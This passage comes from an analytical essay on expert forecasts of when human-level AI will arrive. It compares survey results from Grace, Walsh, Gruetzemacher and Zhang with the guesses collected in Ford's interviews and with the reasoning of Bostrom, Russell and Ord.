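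The survey can't separate these explanations. Slate Star Codex concluded that it is hard to argue that AI experts have a strong opinion on the date. That seems right, because a well-formed belief about when machines will surpass human workers shouldn't shift by half a century when the question asks about "occupations" instead of "tasks".

The team also tried a third approach, which came from Robin Hanson. They asked researchers how far their subfield had advanced towards human-level ability since they entered it, so that analysts could project the same pace forwards. Hanson had informally asked about ten experts similar questions, and most of their answers implied that human-level ability was more than two centuries away. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list updated until 2024, says that the 2016 answers did not seem to imply such long timelines, though nobody had analysed them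 carefully.

### Walsh's survey and the title of *2062*

Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, suspected that the 2012–13 poll gave early dates because AGI enthusiasts were so eager to answer it. He kept its easier definition of HLMI, which covered most professions rather than every task, and put the question to different experts. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) reports replies from 200 authors at two general AI conferences and from 101 robotics specialists. For comparison, he surveyed 548 readers of the news website The Conversation, who followed a link in an article about a poker-playing program.

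| Group | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Median 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers expected HLMI more than twenty years earlier than either group of experts did. Their 50% date was almost the same as the 2040 median from the 2012–13 poll. Across all three groups, people who expected HLMI later also tended to think fewer occupations were at risk.

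These results help explain why forecasts seemed to get later just as AI was improving quickly. Grace was surprised that her survey gave a later date than its predecessors, and suggested that the stricter definition of HLMI might be responsible. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex thought the more mainstream sample was a more likely cause. Walsh changed the sample and kept the old definition, and his experts' dates were still more than twenty years later than 2040. This supports Alexander's explanation, though it doesn't show that the definition had no effect.

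Grace and colleagues read Walsh's survey differently, as a sign that experts outside machine learning held much the same views as those within it. They called his question "almost identical" to theirs and noted that their own median, 2057, was close to his. But elsewhere in the paper they described the definition that Walsh used as less demanding, and said that a less demanding definition should produce earlier dates. His experts gave slightly later ones. If he had asked about every task instead of most professions, they might well have given even later dates, which would mean that the two groups agreed less closely than the dates suggest.

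The year 2062 doesn't appear in Walsh's paper. He told Michael Brooks in an interview for Baku magazine that it was the median of the dates given by 300 colleagues, which must mean the AI and robotics experts combined. With group medians of 2061 and 2065, and two-thirds of the experts in the AI group, 2062 is about what one would expect. He also chose 2062 because his daughter would then be the age he was when he wrote the book.

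The questionnaire offered only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", so no respondent could have answered 2062. Walsh found that median by interpolating, assuming that answers were spread evenly between neighbouring options. To use invented percentages, if 40% of experts had chosen 2050 or earlier and 60% had chosen 2075 or earlier, the median would lie halfway between those options, in the middle of 2062. The experts' actual answers show only that the 50% date lay between 2050 and 2075. The 90% dates are less reliable because they fall after 2100, where there was no later year to interpolate towards. Walsh does not say how he arrived at 2109 and 2118.

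Publicity for the book made the date sound much more certain. UNSW (2018), Walsh's university, announced that he "considers 2062 the year that artificial intelligence will match human intelligence". Its launch article, *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), attributed the date to "the experts" and gave no probability.

Walsh's text is a little more careful. In the opening chapter of the German edition, *2062* (Walsh, 2019), he writes that machines will be as intelligent as people "around" 2062, but he gives no range. According to the review site Mal Warwick on Books, he gives the experts' 90% date elsewhere in the book as 2112. That falls between the two groups' 90% dates, as the pooled figure should. The reviewer puts the number of professionals at 500, but the paper has 301 experts.

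### The polls at Puerto Rico and Asilomar

Tegmark's figures came from informal polls at two conferences he had helped to organise. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, brought together AI researchers and others in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar in California two years later to discuss how to make AI beneficial. The median estimate for human-level AI was around the middle of the century, though some guesses ran to hundreds of years. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark mainly concluded that leading experts disagree, so nobody knows when it will arrive.

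This was a fair reading, and such polls can't support much more. Invitees to a conference on the risks and benefits of advanced AI are likely to take the prospect more seriously than most researchers do. If the median moved by several years between the two meetings, a different guest list could easily be the cause. AI Impacts' list of 20 timeline surveys includes neither poll, although it includes Hanson's informal questions to about ten people. Tegmark probably had little chance to use better evidence, since Grace and her colleagues released their results only three months before his book came out.

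### Two surveys from 2018 and 2019

The next large surveys tested how much the definition mattered. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, approached people at three AI conferences in summer 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They avoided terms such as AGI and asked about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people were then paid to do. Respondents forecast when AI could do a given share of these tasks at least as well as a typical human. Some questions allowed a collection of specialised systems, while others required a single broadly capable system.

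In the combined forecasts, a broadly capable system had a 50% chance of managing 90% of human tasks within 33 years and 99% of them within 56 years. These figures exclude respondents who answered more than 5,000 years, which the authors read as "never". Fifteen people gave such answers for the 99% scenarios and eight for the broad 90% scenario.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang, one of Grace's co-authors, led a new survey of people who had published at NeurIPS (the renamed NIPS) and ICML. Zhang and colleagues used 296 responses and defined "human-level machine intelligence" as machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Together, respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060. (AI Impacts lists the date as 2059.) Once again, respondents from Asia gave shorter timelines than those from North America, and people who named years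 gave shorter timelines than people who named probabilities.

| Survey | Event | Combined or median 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2138 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
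| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, by a broadly capable system | 2051 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, by a broadly capable system | 2074 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |

Several of these dates fall close to 2060, although the surveys asked about very different events. Doing most professions as well as a typical person should be much easier than doing everything better and more cheaply than anyone. Respondents may have skimmed the definition and given their date for "human-level AI" in general. Gruetzemacher and colleagues got clearly different dates for 90% and 99% of tasks, probably because each person saw both questions and could tell that one was harder. The agreement around 2060 is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. It is weaker still because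 the surveys drew on overlapping groups of researchers.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. They could match 49 of them to their earlier answers, and asked those people about HLMI under the old definition. In a little over three years, the group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

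### What Ord reported from the 2016 survey

Ord uses the survey by Grace and colleagues in *The Precipice*. His main text gives its estimates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a 50% chance by 2061 and a 10% chance as soon as 2025. He explains only in an endnote that some participants were asked about occupations instead, which moved the 50% date to 2138 and the 10% date to 2036. He warns there that the estimate may be quite unstable.

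In the main text, Ord asks readers to interpret the figures with care, then concludes that the expert community, on average, regards AGI as plausible within a decade and more likely than not within a century. The first claim relies on the averaged curve, which a minority with short timelines pulled upwards. The typical respondent asked directly about the next ten years gave HLMI a 1% chance. The second claim is true of HLMI but not of full automation of labour, which reaches 50% only after 122 years in the combined forecast in Ord's endnote.

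## The researchers' guesses in Architects of Intelligence and other collections

The surveys gathered dates from hundreds of researchers but very little about their reasons. For *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford, a futurist known for a bestseller about automation, interviewed 23 prominent people at length, most of them AI researchers, and asked each to name a year for AGI's arrival. Most of the 18 who did gave dates decades later than those in the surveys, and the interviews give some idea of why.

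### How Ford collected the guesses

Ford conducted the interviews between February and August 2018, and nearly all lasted at least an hour. His publisher's staff transcribed and edited the recordings, and each interviewee could then revise the text and add to it. The printed answers are therefore positions that the interviewees were willing to stand by, more considered than remarks at a conference and perhaps a little more cautious.

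Ford chose people for their prominence and admitted that any such choice is subjective. Nineteen of the 23 worked in the United States, and seven had current or past ties to Google or its parent company, Alphabet. A few weren't AI researchers in the usual sense. He included Bostrom so that the book would properly cover the risk of losing control of AI, and Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur whose company works on connecting brains to computers. Ford also interviewed Oren Etzioni, who had polled the AAAI fellows two years earlier.

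Ford discussed jobs, the risks of AI and the path to AGI in every conversation. On AGI, he asked in what year human-level AI "might be achieved, with a 50 percent probability". That is the same probability as the 50% dates in the surveys, but he had no fixed definition of human-level AI. His glossary describes AGI as "a true thinking machine" and gives examples from films and television, including HAL from *2001* and Mr Data from *Star Trek*. With one interviewee he talked about general reasoning, then switched to a two-hour version of the Turing test when the first question didn't produce a date.

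Five people refused to name a year, despite Ford's efforts to persuade them. Only two of the other 18 let him print their names beside their guesses. Ray Kurzweil, who was working at Google, said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, said 2200. These were the earliest and latest guesses.

### The 18 guesses

| Year | Years after 2018 | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
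| 2029 | 11 | 1 |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 |
| 2088 | 70 | 1 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 |
| 2168 | 150 | 2 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 |
| 2200 | 182 | 1 |

The 18 waiting times add up to 1,465 years, so the mean is 81 years, or 2099, as Ford reported. He didn't give a median, but it is 2093, halfway between the ninth and tenth answers (2088 and 2098). The mean is only six years later than the median, compared with 41 years in the 2012–13 poll, because nobody in Ford's group named a date many centuries away.

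Only four of the 18 guesses in Ford's list are for 2040 or earlier, and the next is 2068. Nearly all the surveys' main results fall in that gap, including 2050 for the most-cited researchers in the 2012–13 poll, 2061 for the 2016 survey, and 2062, the year in Walsh's title.

The five refusals make the median somewhat uncertain, but including those researchers' guesses could not bring it into line with the surveys. The median for the whole group of 23 would be 2068 if all five had privately favoured years before 2040, and 2118 if all five had favoured years after 2200.

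Ford concluded that his interviewees, taken together, saw AGI as at least 50 years away and perhaps 100 or more. Fourteen of the 18 gave a year at least 50 years ahead, and seven gave one at least 100 years ahead. But these were the years by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, and somebody who answered 2068 may still have seen a fair chance of AGI in the 2030s. Ford didn't ask for 10% dates, so the list doesn't show how seriously these people took an early arrival.

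### Why they were later than the polls

Ford called his average "quite pessimistic" beside other surveys, most of which he placed between 2040 and 2050. He was comparing a mean with figures that were mostly medians. A fairer comparison puts each beside its own kind:

| Group | Median 50% date | Mean 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's interviewees, 2018 | 2093 | 2099 |
| 2012–13 poll, everyone | 2040 | 2081 |
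| 2012–13 poll, most-cited researchers | 2050 | 2072 |

Ford's group gave later dates than the earlier poll as a whole, by 53 years for the median but only 18 for the mean. The range of 2040 to 2050 also leaves out the 2016 survey, which is on the AI Impacts list that Ford cited. His group's median falls between that survey's medians for human-level AI (2056 or later) and for occupations (2106 or later).

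Chance is unlikely to explain the remaining difference. If prominent researchers were as likely to name a year before 2061 as a year after it, at least 14 of 18 would name a later year about 1.5% of the time. But Ford didn't pick people at random, so his choices could still explain the difference.

Those choices probably matter most. Ford names seven interviewees who built their careers on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, which was behind most of AI's recent successes. He describes most of the others as agnostic about deep learning or even critical of it. Anyone who thinks the leading method will stall has reason to expect AGI to take a long time. Eminence by itself explains less, since the 2016 survey found that neither citations nor seniority predicted respondents' timelines.

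Geography might explain more. Most of Ford's interviewees worked in the United States, and their group's median of 75 years is almost the same as the 76 years from US-educated researchers in the 2016 survey. But the match could easily be a coincidence. More than half of the 19 who worked in the United States came from other countries, and Brooks, for example, took his first degree in Australia.

Asking in conversation also changed who answered. A sceptic can delete an emailed questionnaire, as most recipients presumably did, but Ford's interviewees had already agreed to talk to him, and he pressed them for a number. He got one from 78% of them, compared with 21% of the researchers contacted in 2016. His list is therefore less biased towards enthusiasts than some earlier polls.

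The order of Ford's questions may also have made the guesses later. He often asked about obstacles to AGI before he asked when it would arrive, so people had just described several unsolved problems when they chose a year. Question order probably made some dates later in the 2016 survey too, but Ford didn't vary his, so there is no way to check whether it affected his interviews. Asking for a year rather than a probability should have made the guesses earlier, as it did in 2016.

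Many of the guesses are rough. Thirteen of the 18 fall a multiple of ten years after 2018, eight of them exactly 50, 100 or 150 years after. Three more are round calendar years. "A hundred years" in a conversation may mean little more than "a very long time". Still, moving every answer of 50, 100 or 150 years by a decade in either direction would leave the median at 2093.

Anonymity doesn't explain the late dates either, since the surveys hadn't published individuals' names. It may have helped people to be frank, particularly those whose employers were raising money for AI or trying to calm fears about it, but frankness could have made the guesses earlier as well as later. The main drawback of anonymity is that nobody can match 16 of the guesses to the arguments in the interviews, or hold the guessers accountable for them.

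### What the researchers thought was missing

The interviews are on the record, and several people who wouldn't publicly commit to a year spoke openly about the obstacles to AGI. According to James Vincent of The Verge, quoted in Mind Matters' *What Are the “Architects of Intelligence” actually designing?*, some of the 23 thought researchers already had most of the basic tools for AGI, while others thought many fundamental breakthroughs were still to come. People from deep learning expected neural networks to keep driving progress. People from other parts of AI tended to want something more, such as symbolic logic, in which a program reasons by applying explicit rules to statements.

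Even the pioneers of deep learning did not think AGI was close. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, told Ford that the field was far from human-level AI. He thought more data and computing power might not be enough, because systems lacked basic ingredients such as an understanding of cause and effect. A person who has never had a car crash can imagine one and work out what to do, but a system that has only learned the statistics of its examples performs badly in situations unlike them. He also doubted that a computer could learn what words mean just by reading huge amounts of text, and wanted it to connect words with images, objects or actions.

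When Ford asked for his best guess at a date, Bengio refused. "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," he said, adding only that AGI would not come in the next few years. In a comparison he credited to his friend Yann LeCun, he said researchers had nearly climbed one hill and could now see more hills that had been hidden from below, but couldn't tell how many lay behind those.

LeCun, who was at Facebook, said AGI "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years", but he had no doubt that it would come eventually. The first obstacle, he said, was self-supervised learning, his term for getting machines to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do in their first months. By the time anyone tells a child "this is a cat", the child already knows that objects persist when hidden and fall when dropped. He thought a breakthrough might come in two years and need another ten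 to work properly, or might take ten or twenty years to arrive. He expected other problems to turn up after that, so he allowed much longer for AGI itself.

Andrew Ng, who had helped found the Google Brain research team, thought the public mistook rapid progress in systems for particular jobs, such as speech recognition or online advertising, for rapid progress towards AGI. He hoped to see AGI in his lifetime but thought there was a good chance it would take longer.

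Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind to build AGI and ran the company, had a more definite plan. He expected to get there largely through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from rewards. He argued that the brain, the only known example of general intelligence, uses a form of it, so the method must work if engineers can scale it up enough. This reasoning gave him the confidence to persist when an experiment failed. But it doesn't imply a timeline, and Hassabis didn't offer a date when Ford asked about the path to AGI. He said the remaining milestones were all a long way off: learning abstract concepts and applying them to unfamiliar problems, understanding language better, and using the new methods to manipulate symbols as older AI programs had done.

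The researchers disagreed more sharply about symbols than about dates. Ford groups Judea Pearl and the psychologist Gary Marcus with the people who saw deep learning as one tool among several. Pearl won the Turing Award partly for bringing probability into AI, and is also known for his work on cause and effect, the ingredient Bengio said was missing. LeCun, who had debated Marcus on the day of his interview with Ford, agreed that a neural network needs some built-in structure, but thought that in the long run it would need much less than Marcus thought. Geoffrey Hinton, whose students' success in a 2012 image-recognition contest had set off the boom in deep learning, dismissed hybrids. He compared their supporters to carmakers who accept that electric motors are good and then use one to inject petrol into the engine.

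Hinton also objected to the usual picture of AGI, and didn't expect anyone to build a single, general-purpose machine like Mr Data. He expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things while remaining much worse at others, with human-level reasoning among the last abilities to arrive. He thought very advanced intelligence would also need a community of systems, because no single one could take in enough data. Ford then asked when a machine or group of machines could hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. Hinton saw a reasonable probability that it would happen in "somewhere between 10 and 100 years", and a very small one that it would happen before the end of the next decade. (He has since shortened his estimate considerably.) He added that something else, such as a nuclear war, had a big chance of wiping out humanity within the century.

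That answer can't be turned into a 50% date. The range covers most of the guesses in Ford's list, and Hinton didn't say how much probability he put inside it. He also allowed for disasters, which respondents to the 2012–13 poll had to assume wouldn't happen. But his reply shows that he thought the question was badly framed and that he was very unsure of the answer, neither of which would be clear from a single year.

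### Kurzweil against Brooks

The two people who gave a year on the record had nearly opposite views of how technology improves. Kurzweil's case for 2029 rests on exponential growth. If something doubles at regular intervals, most of the change comes in the last few doublings, so a forecaster who assumes the recent pace will stay constant will expect the result far too late. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* reports that Kurzweil accused his colleagues of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people who work on a problem every day to see its difficulties and miss the acceleration. Ford told Axios that engineer's pessimism was at play, and that the question was whether the pessimists or the optimists were right.

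Brooks replied that some things grow exponentially but most don't. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, worked because engineers could halve the size of a component without losing the information it carried. A smaller battery, by contrast, holds less energy. Brooks told Ford that Gordon Moore had made this distinction in his original 1965 paper, and that Silicon Valley investors lost money on green technology when they forgot it.

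He thought deep learning was an especially poor basis for extrapolation. Researchers had developed its main algorithm in the 1980s and then largely written it off, along with about a hundred other ideas. Thirty years later, with some additions and much more computing power, it worked superbly, and nobody had predicted which of these ideas would succeed. Brains rely on hundreds of algorithms, so in his view AGI would need hundreds more such successes, each just as hard to foresee. He said that existing programs had no memory of experience and no sense that today was a different day from yesterday, and that a chess program did not know what a game was.

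Neither argument fully supports its date. Kurzweil's requires machine intelligence to improve as fast as computing gets cheaper, and cheaper chips don't guarantee that. Brooks's examples show that exponential trends have limits, but batteries are a weak guide to software. He also had a rule of thumb that a technology isn't ready to be a product until at least 30 years after its first laboratory demonstration. Nobody had demonstrated AGI by 2018, so the rule excludes a product before about 2048. The remaining century and a half comes from his belief that hundreds of algorithms are still missing, and he told Ford that 2200 was "just a guess".

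### Russell on breakthroughs that nobody can schedule

Stuart Russell agreed with Brooks that new ideas were necessary but did not think they would take centuries. In the chapter *Stuart J. Russell*, Ford asked the Berkeley professor whether the concepts needed for AGI already existed. Russell thought many did. Logic gave researchers ways to represent knowledge and reason with it, and he thought probabilistic programming could combine that kind of expressive power with learning.

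Russell described two missing pieces in detail. The first was understanding language well enough to reason from what it says. His test was whether a machine could read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, showing its derivations, rather than answer multiple-choice questions. The second was acting over long periods. AlphaZero could look 20 or 30 moves ahead in a board game, but a person typing a single paragraph sends tens of millions of commands to their muscles, so looking 30 commands ahead would cover only a few milliseconds. People plan in layers. Someone who decides to fly to Paris tomorrow breaks the trip into smaller steps and never thinks about individual muscles. He said that nobody knew how a machine could invent such layers for itself.

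These breakthroughs, he told Ford, "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", so there was no way to calculate when they would come. He gave an example from physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of the time, expressed the consensus that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning, was annoyed by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction about 16 hours after Rutherford had spoken.

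The story is a good warning against confident pessimism, but it is less helpful as a guide to timing. It is a single case chosen for its surprising end, and plenty of other predictions that something would never happen have held up. Szilard also had only the idea in 1933, and the first reactor ran nine years later, in 1942. LeCun allowed for a similar delay between an idea and a working device.

Russell said that, when pressed, he sometimes answered that he expected AGI in "my children's lifetime". He admitted that this was a hedge, since medicine might make those lives much longer. He thought AGI was certainly not thousands of years away and probably not even hundreds, because researchers could already describe the missing breakthroughs and had some inkling of the solutions, and because more clever people with more money were working on them than ever before.

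Unlike Russell, Hassabis thought that engineers could reach general intelligence by scaling up a known method, adding other techniques and solving many technical problems along the way. If he was right, trends in computing power and spending are relevant evidence about the date. If Russell was right that the missing pieces had nothing to do with scale, those trends are nearly irrelevant, and forecasters have little to go on but the general rate of discovery. We cannot tell from the list of 18 guessed years which of these views lay behind each guess.

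### The answers in IEEE Spectrum

A year before Ford's interviews, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked several of the same people a similar question. *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked when computers would be "as capable as the brain" and let each person answer as they liked.

| Person | Answer |
|---|---|
| Robin Hanson, economist | About a century with brain emulations, two to four centuries without them |
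| Martine Rothblatt, founder of a transhumanist organisation | In the 21st century |
| Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM Watson | No date; traits such as empathy might elude machines for a long time |
| Ray Kurzweil | By 2029 |
| Nick Bostrom | A small number of decades is credible, with great uncertainty either way |
| Rodney Brooks | Well over 100 years, maybe many hundreds |
| Gary Marcus | 20 to 50 years, for reading and reasoning about new situations |
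| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | Soon |

Hanson gave a two-part answer, which he would have had to combine on a questionnaire that asked for a single year. His 50% date could be a century or several centuries away, depending on how likely he thought emulations were. Brooks changed the question to when machines would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, which adds a requirement that many researchers would leave out. He also volunteered an estimate of 50 to 100 years for machines as intelligent and conscious as dogs, but without a dog's sense of smell.

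Marcus, one of deep learning's best-known critics, told IEEE Spectrum that existing techniques weren't strong enough for the hard problems in language and common sense. Yet his estimate of 20 to 50 years was shorter than the 50 to 100 that LeCun, a founder of deep learning, suggested to Ford the following year. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Marcus was estimating when a narrower set of abilities would arrive. Still, critics of the current method don't always give late dates, because they may expect a better method to turn up.

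Schmidhuber based his "soon" almost entirely on hardware. He said computing had become about ten times cheaper every five years for 75 years, a total factor of a million billion. He expected cheap devices to soon have the raw power of one human brain, and to match ten billion brains a few decades later. At that rate, going from one brain to ten billion would take ten five-year periods, so "a few decades" means about fifty years.

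Bostrom made a similar comparison, but more cautiously. He estimated that the brain's cortex performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and he thought it shouldn't take too long for hardware to roughly match the brain. Most of his uncertainty came from algorithms, where progress was harder to predict. Schmidhuber's argument can be used to estimate when there will be enough computing power, but predicting AGI from it also requires assuming that the right programs will be ready at about the same time.

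### Brockman's essay collections

John Brockman gave his contributors even more freedom. Counting the years mentioned in his two collections would over-represent writers with strong opinions about timing, since someone who considered the date unknowable could write about something else. Ford's results include five refusals, but an essay collection doesn't show which contributors would have refused to give a year.

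Free-form answers are better at exposing confusion over the question itself. In a review of *Possible Minds* and Ford's book, quoted by Mind Matters, Kelsey Piper of Vox found that the contributors agreed on which questions were important but disagreed on almost everything else, including basic definitions. If two people mean different things by general AI, some of the gap between their dates comes from their definitions rather than from different expectations about the future.

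Piper also noticed that many of the essayists seemed worried about another "AI winter", a period when progress stalls and funding dries up, as had happened more than once since the 1960s. That worry is a reason for a late date that has little to do with how difficult AGI is. When Ford raised the subject, Hinton replied that earlier booms had collapsed because AI failed to deliver on its promises, whereas neural networks were already recognising speech on people's phones and translating text for Google.

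## The authors' own estimates

The authors' own estimates only sometimes match the poll dates in their books. Walsh put his experts' median in his title, and Ord built on the 2016 survey. But Bostrom disagreed in print with the poll he had helped to run, and Russell thought superintelligence was further off than most of his colleagues did.

### Bostrom's early case for superintelligence

Sixteen years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century", or by about 2033. Bostrom first asked how fast hardware must be to match a brain and when someone would build it.

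For a high estimate, he multiplied four rough figures. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the connections that carry signals between neurons. Each synapse transmits about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains perhaps 5 bits of information:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom's high estimate of the brain's computing power was 10¹⁷ operations per second. His low estimate, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with robot-vision programs that also detect edges in images. This let Moravec estimate how much computing the retina's neurons do and scale up to the whole brain. Bostrom thought the true figure might be far below his high estimate but not far above it, because large groups of neurons often fire together just to overcome background noise.

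In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speed doubles every T years, a machine N times as fast arrives after T × log₂ N years. The low estimate required a machine about 67 times as fast, or six doublings. With the doubling times Bostrom considered, 12 and 18 months, that machine would arrive in early 2004 or early 2007, though he wrote 2004 to 2008. The high estimate, before rounding, required a machine about 167,000 times as fast. That takes a little over 17 doublings and gives his other two dates, 2015 and 2024.

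These would be the world's best supercomputers, which AI researchers couldn't normally use, so Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get comparable machines. Adding ten years to his latest date gives 2034, almost exactly the end of the century's first third.

The machines would also need software. Bostrom hoped researchers could copy the brain's basic principles, which would be very hard if each mental ability depended on its own elaborate inborn wiring. He cited evidence that it doesn't. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex therefore looked like a general-purpose learner, perhaps with only two or three learning rules. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that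 neuroscientists would know enough about the cortex in fifteen years, by 2012.

He blamed AI's earlier stagnation on hardware. Computers in the 1970s had about the power of an insect's brain and achieved roughly insect-level intelligence, so their failure was little evidence of what a machine with human-like power could do. He also expected human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because AIs would help design better AIs and programmers could copy one system's skills into another. Even without new software, doubling the hardware's speed would double a program's thinking speed.

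### What happened to the argument

The lower hardware forecast came true. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The high estimate was still out of reach, so this didn't refute him. But it fits an objection from an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, that hardware trends are a poor guide to AI because software is a substantial bottleneck.

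Even the hardware target was uncertain. The same postscript described a new project to simulate brain tissue in fine detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200,000 times Moravec's figure. At Bostrom's doubling rates, closing that gap would take 18 to 26 years. He had also warned in the original paper that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, yet both dates for his high estimate were later than that.

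The software part of the argument looks weaker in hindsight. Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Engineers later used it to train far larger networks, without waiting for neuroscientists to discover the brain's learning rules.

In March 2008 Bostrom added another postscript to the 1998 paper, explaining that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that someone could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. The paper was therefore not quite a forecast, though a reader who saw only the abstract could mistake it for one. Bostrom took ten years to state his overall view, and the paper itself covers the reasons for an early date much more fully than the reasons for a late one.

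### What Bostrom believed in 2014

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom no longer relied on extrapolation, and said the case for taking machine intelligence seriously didn't depend on fitting curves to past growth. After presenting the expert poll, he said that in his view its medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates".

The poll's combined 90% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2075, which left a 10% chance that it would arrive later or never. Bostrom thought the chance of not having HLMI by 2075 "or even 2100" was higher than 10%, even if no disaster disrupted science. He didn't say how much higher. He also gave no 50% date, though his view is consistent with one of 2040.

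His scepticism seems to have come from AI researchers' record. He thought they typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world and overrated their own favourite techniques. But he also noted that people who said machines would "never" do something had repeatedly been wrong. Chess had turned out to need only a surprisingly simple algorithm, and he thought general reasoning might too. Because this record includes errors in both directions, it is a reason to widen a forecast as well as to delay it.

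Lacking better evidence, he concluded from the polls only that it might be reasonable to believe HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later.

Bostrom also thought it more likely than the respondents did that superintelligence would follow soon after HLMI, so he could expect HLMI later than they did and still expect superintelligence sooner. The poll's combined medians were a 90% chance of HLMI by 2075 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, which imply about a 68% chance of both. If Bostrom's figures were instead 80% and 90%, numbers invented here for illustration, the result would be 72%.

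### Russell's eighty years

According to Dihal, Russell recounts in *Human Compatible* that someone at a World Economic Forum meeting asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. He said it might be within his children's lifetime, and stressed that this was "strictly off the record". Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph ran an article about his remarks, illustrated with Terminator robots.

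In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls the arrival of superintelligence "inherently unpredictable", then gives a timeline of "say eighty years", which he describes as considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. Eighty years from publication is 2099. Hanson quotes the passage in his 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*.

Russell gives no probability for his eighty-year estimate, so it's hard to tell how conservative it is. If 2099 were his 50% date, it would be 38 years later than the 2016 survey's. But he probably got eighty years from "my children's lifetime", and someone who expects something within a lifetime is giving a latest likely date rather than a 50% date. It might be fairer to compare 2099 with the surveys' 90% dates, such as 2075 in the 2012–13 poll and 2109 among Walsh's AI experts, and it falls between those two. Russell was also talking about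 superintelligence, while the surveys asked about human-level machines, which should come earlier or at the same time. His estimate would have been typical among the people Ford interviewed, whose average was 81 years.

Russell was "fairly confident" that there was some breathing space because superintelligence required several major breakthroughs. If only one were missing, he wrote, superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly. To use made-up numbers, if three independent breakthroughs each had a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, the chance of getting all three in that time would be 12.5%. Real breakthroughs aren't independent, though, because one may make the next easier or attract the money and people needed to find it.

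He expected some breakthroughs to come fairly soon. In February 2020 he told the Carnegie Council that researchers had more or less figured out vision in the previous decade and would figure out language in the next one, though not perfectly. That would still leave other problems, such as how to combine knowledge with learning.

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell still thought it overly optimistic to suppose that more data or computing power would be enough for AGI. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and that success would take five to 500 years. Russell thought this was still true. The estimate reflects how unpredictable ideas are, but its range begins at five years, which doesn't fit well with confidence that there is still time before AGI arrives.

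Some other dates in *Human Compatible* are illustrations, not estimates. Russell imagines aliens emailing humanity to say that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, an analogy that TIME's *Stuart Russell* repeats, and he asks whether it would be too soon to worry about an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. He does make one shorter forecast, that within a few decades machines might well do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people. Routine labour excludes much of what a superintelligence would have to do, so this forecast is compatible with his eighty-year estimate.

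### How Ord's timeline enters his risk estimate

Ord was much keener to state his estimates publicly. "I'd love to be pinned down," he wrote in *The Precipice* (2020), explaining that other people can correct an estimate only if they can see it.

On AGI, he took the expert community's overall view to be that there was something like a one in two chance that somebody would develop AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task in the coming century. He used this as a working figure for his analysis of AI risk, without trying to derive his own, and then considered what might happen if such agents arrived.

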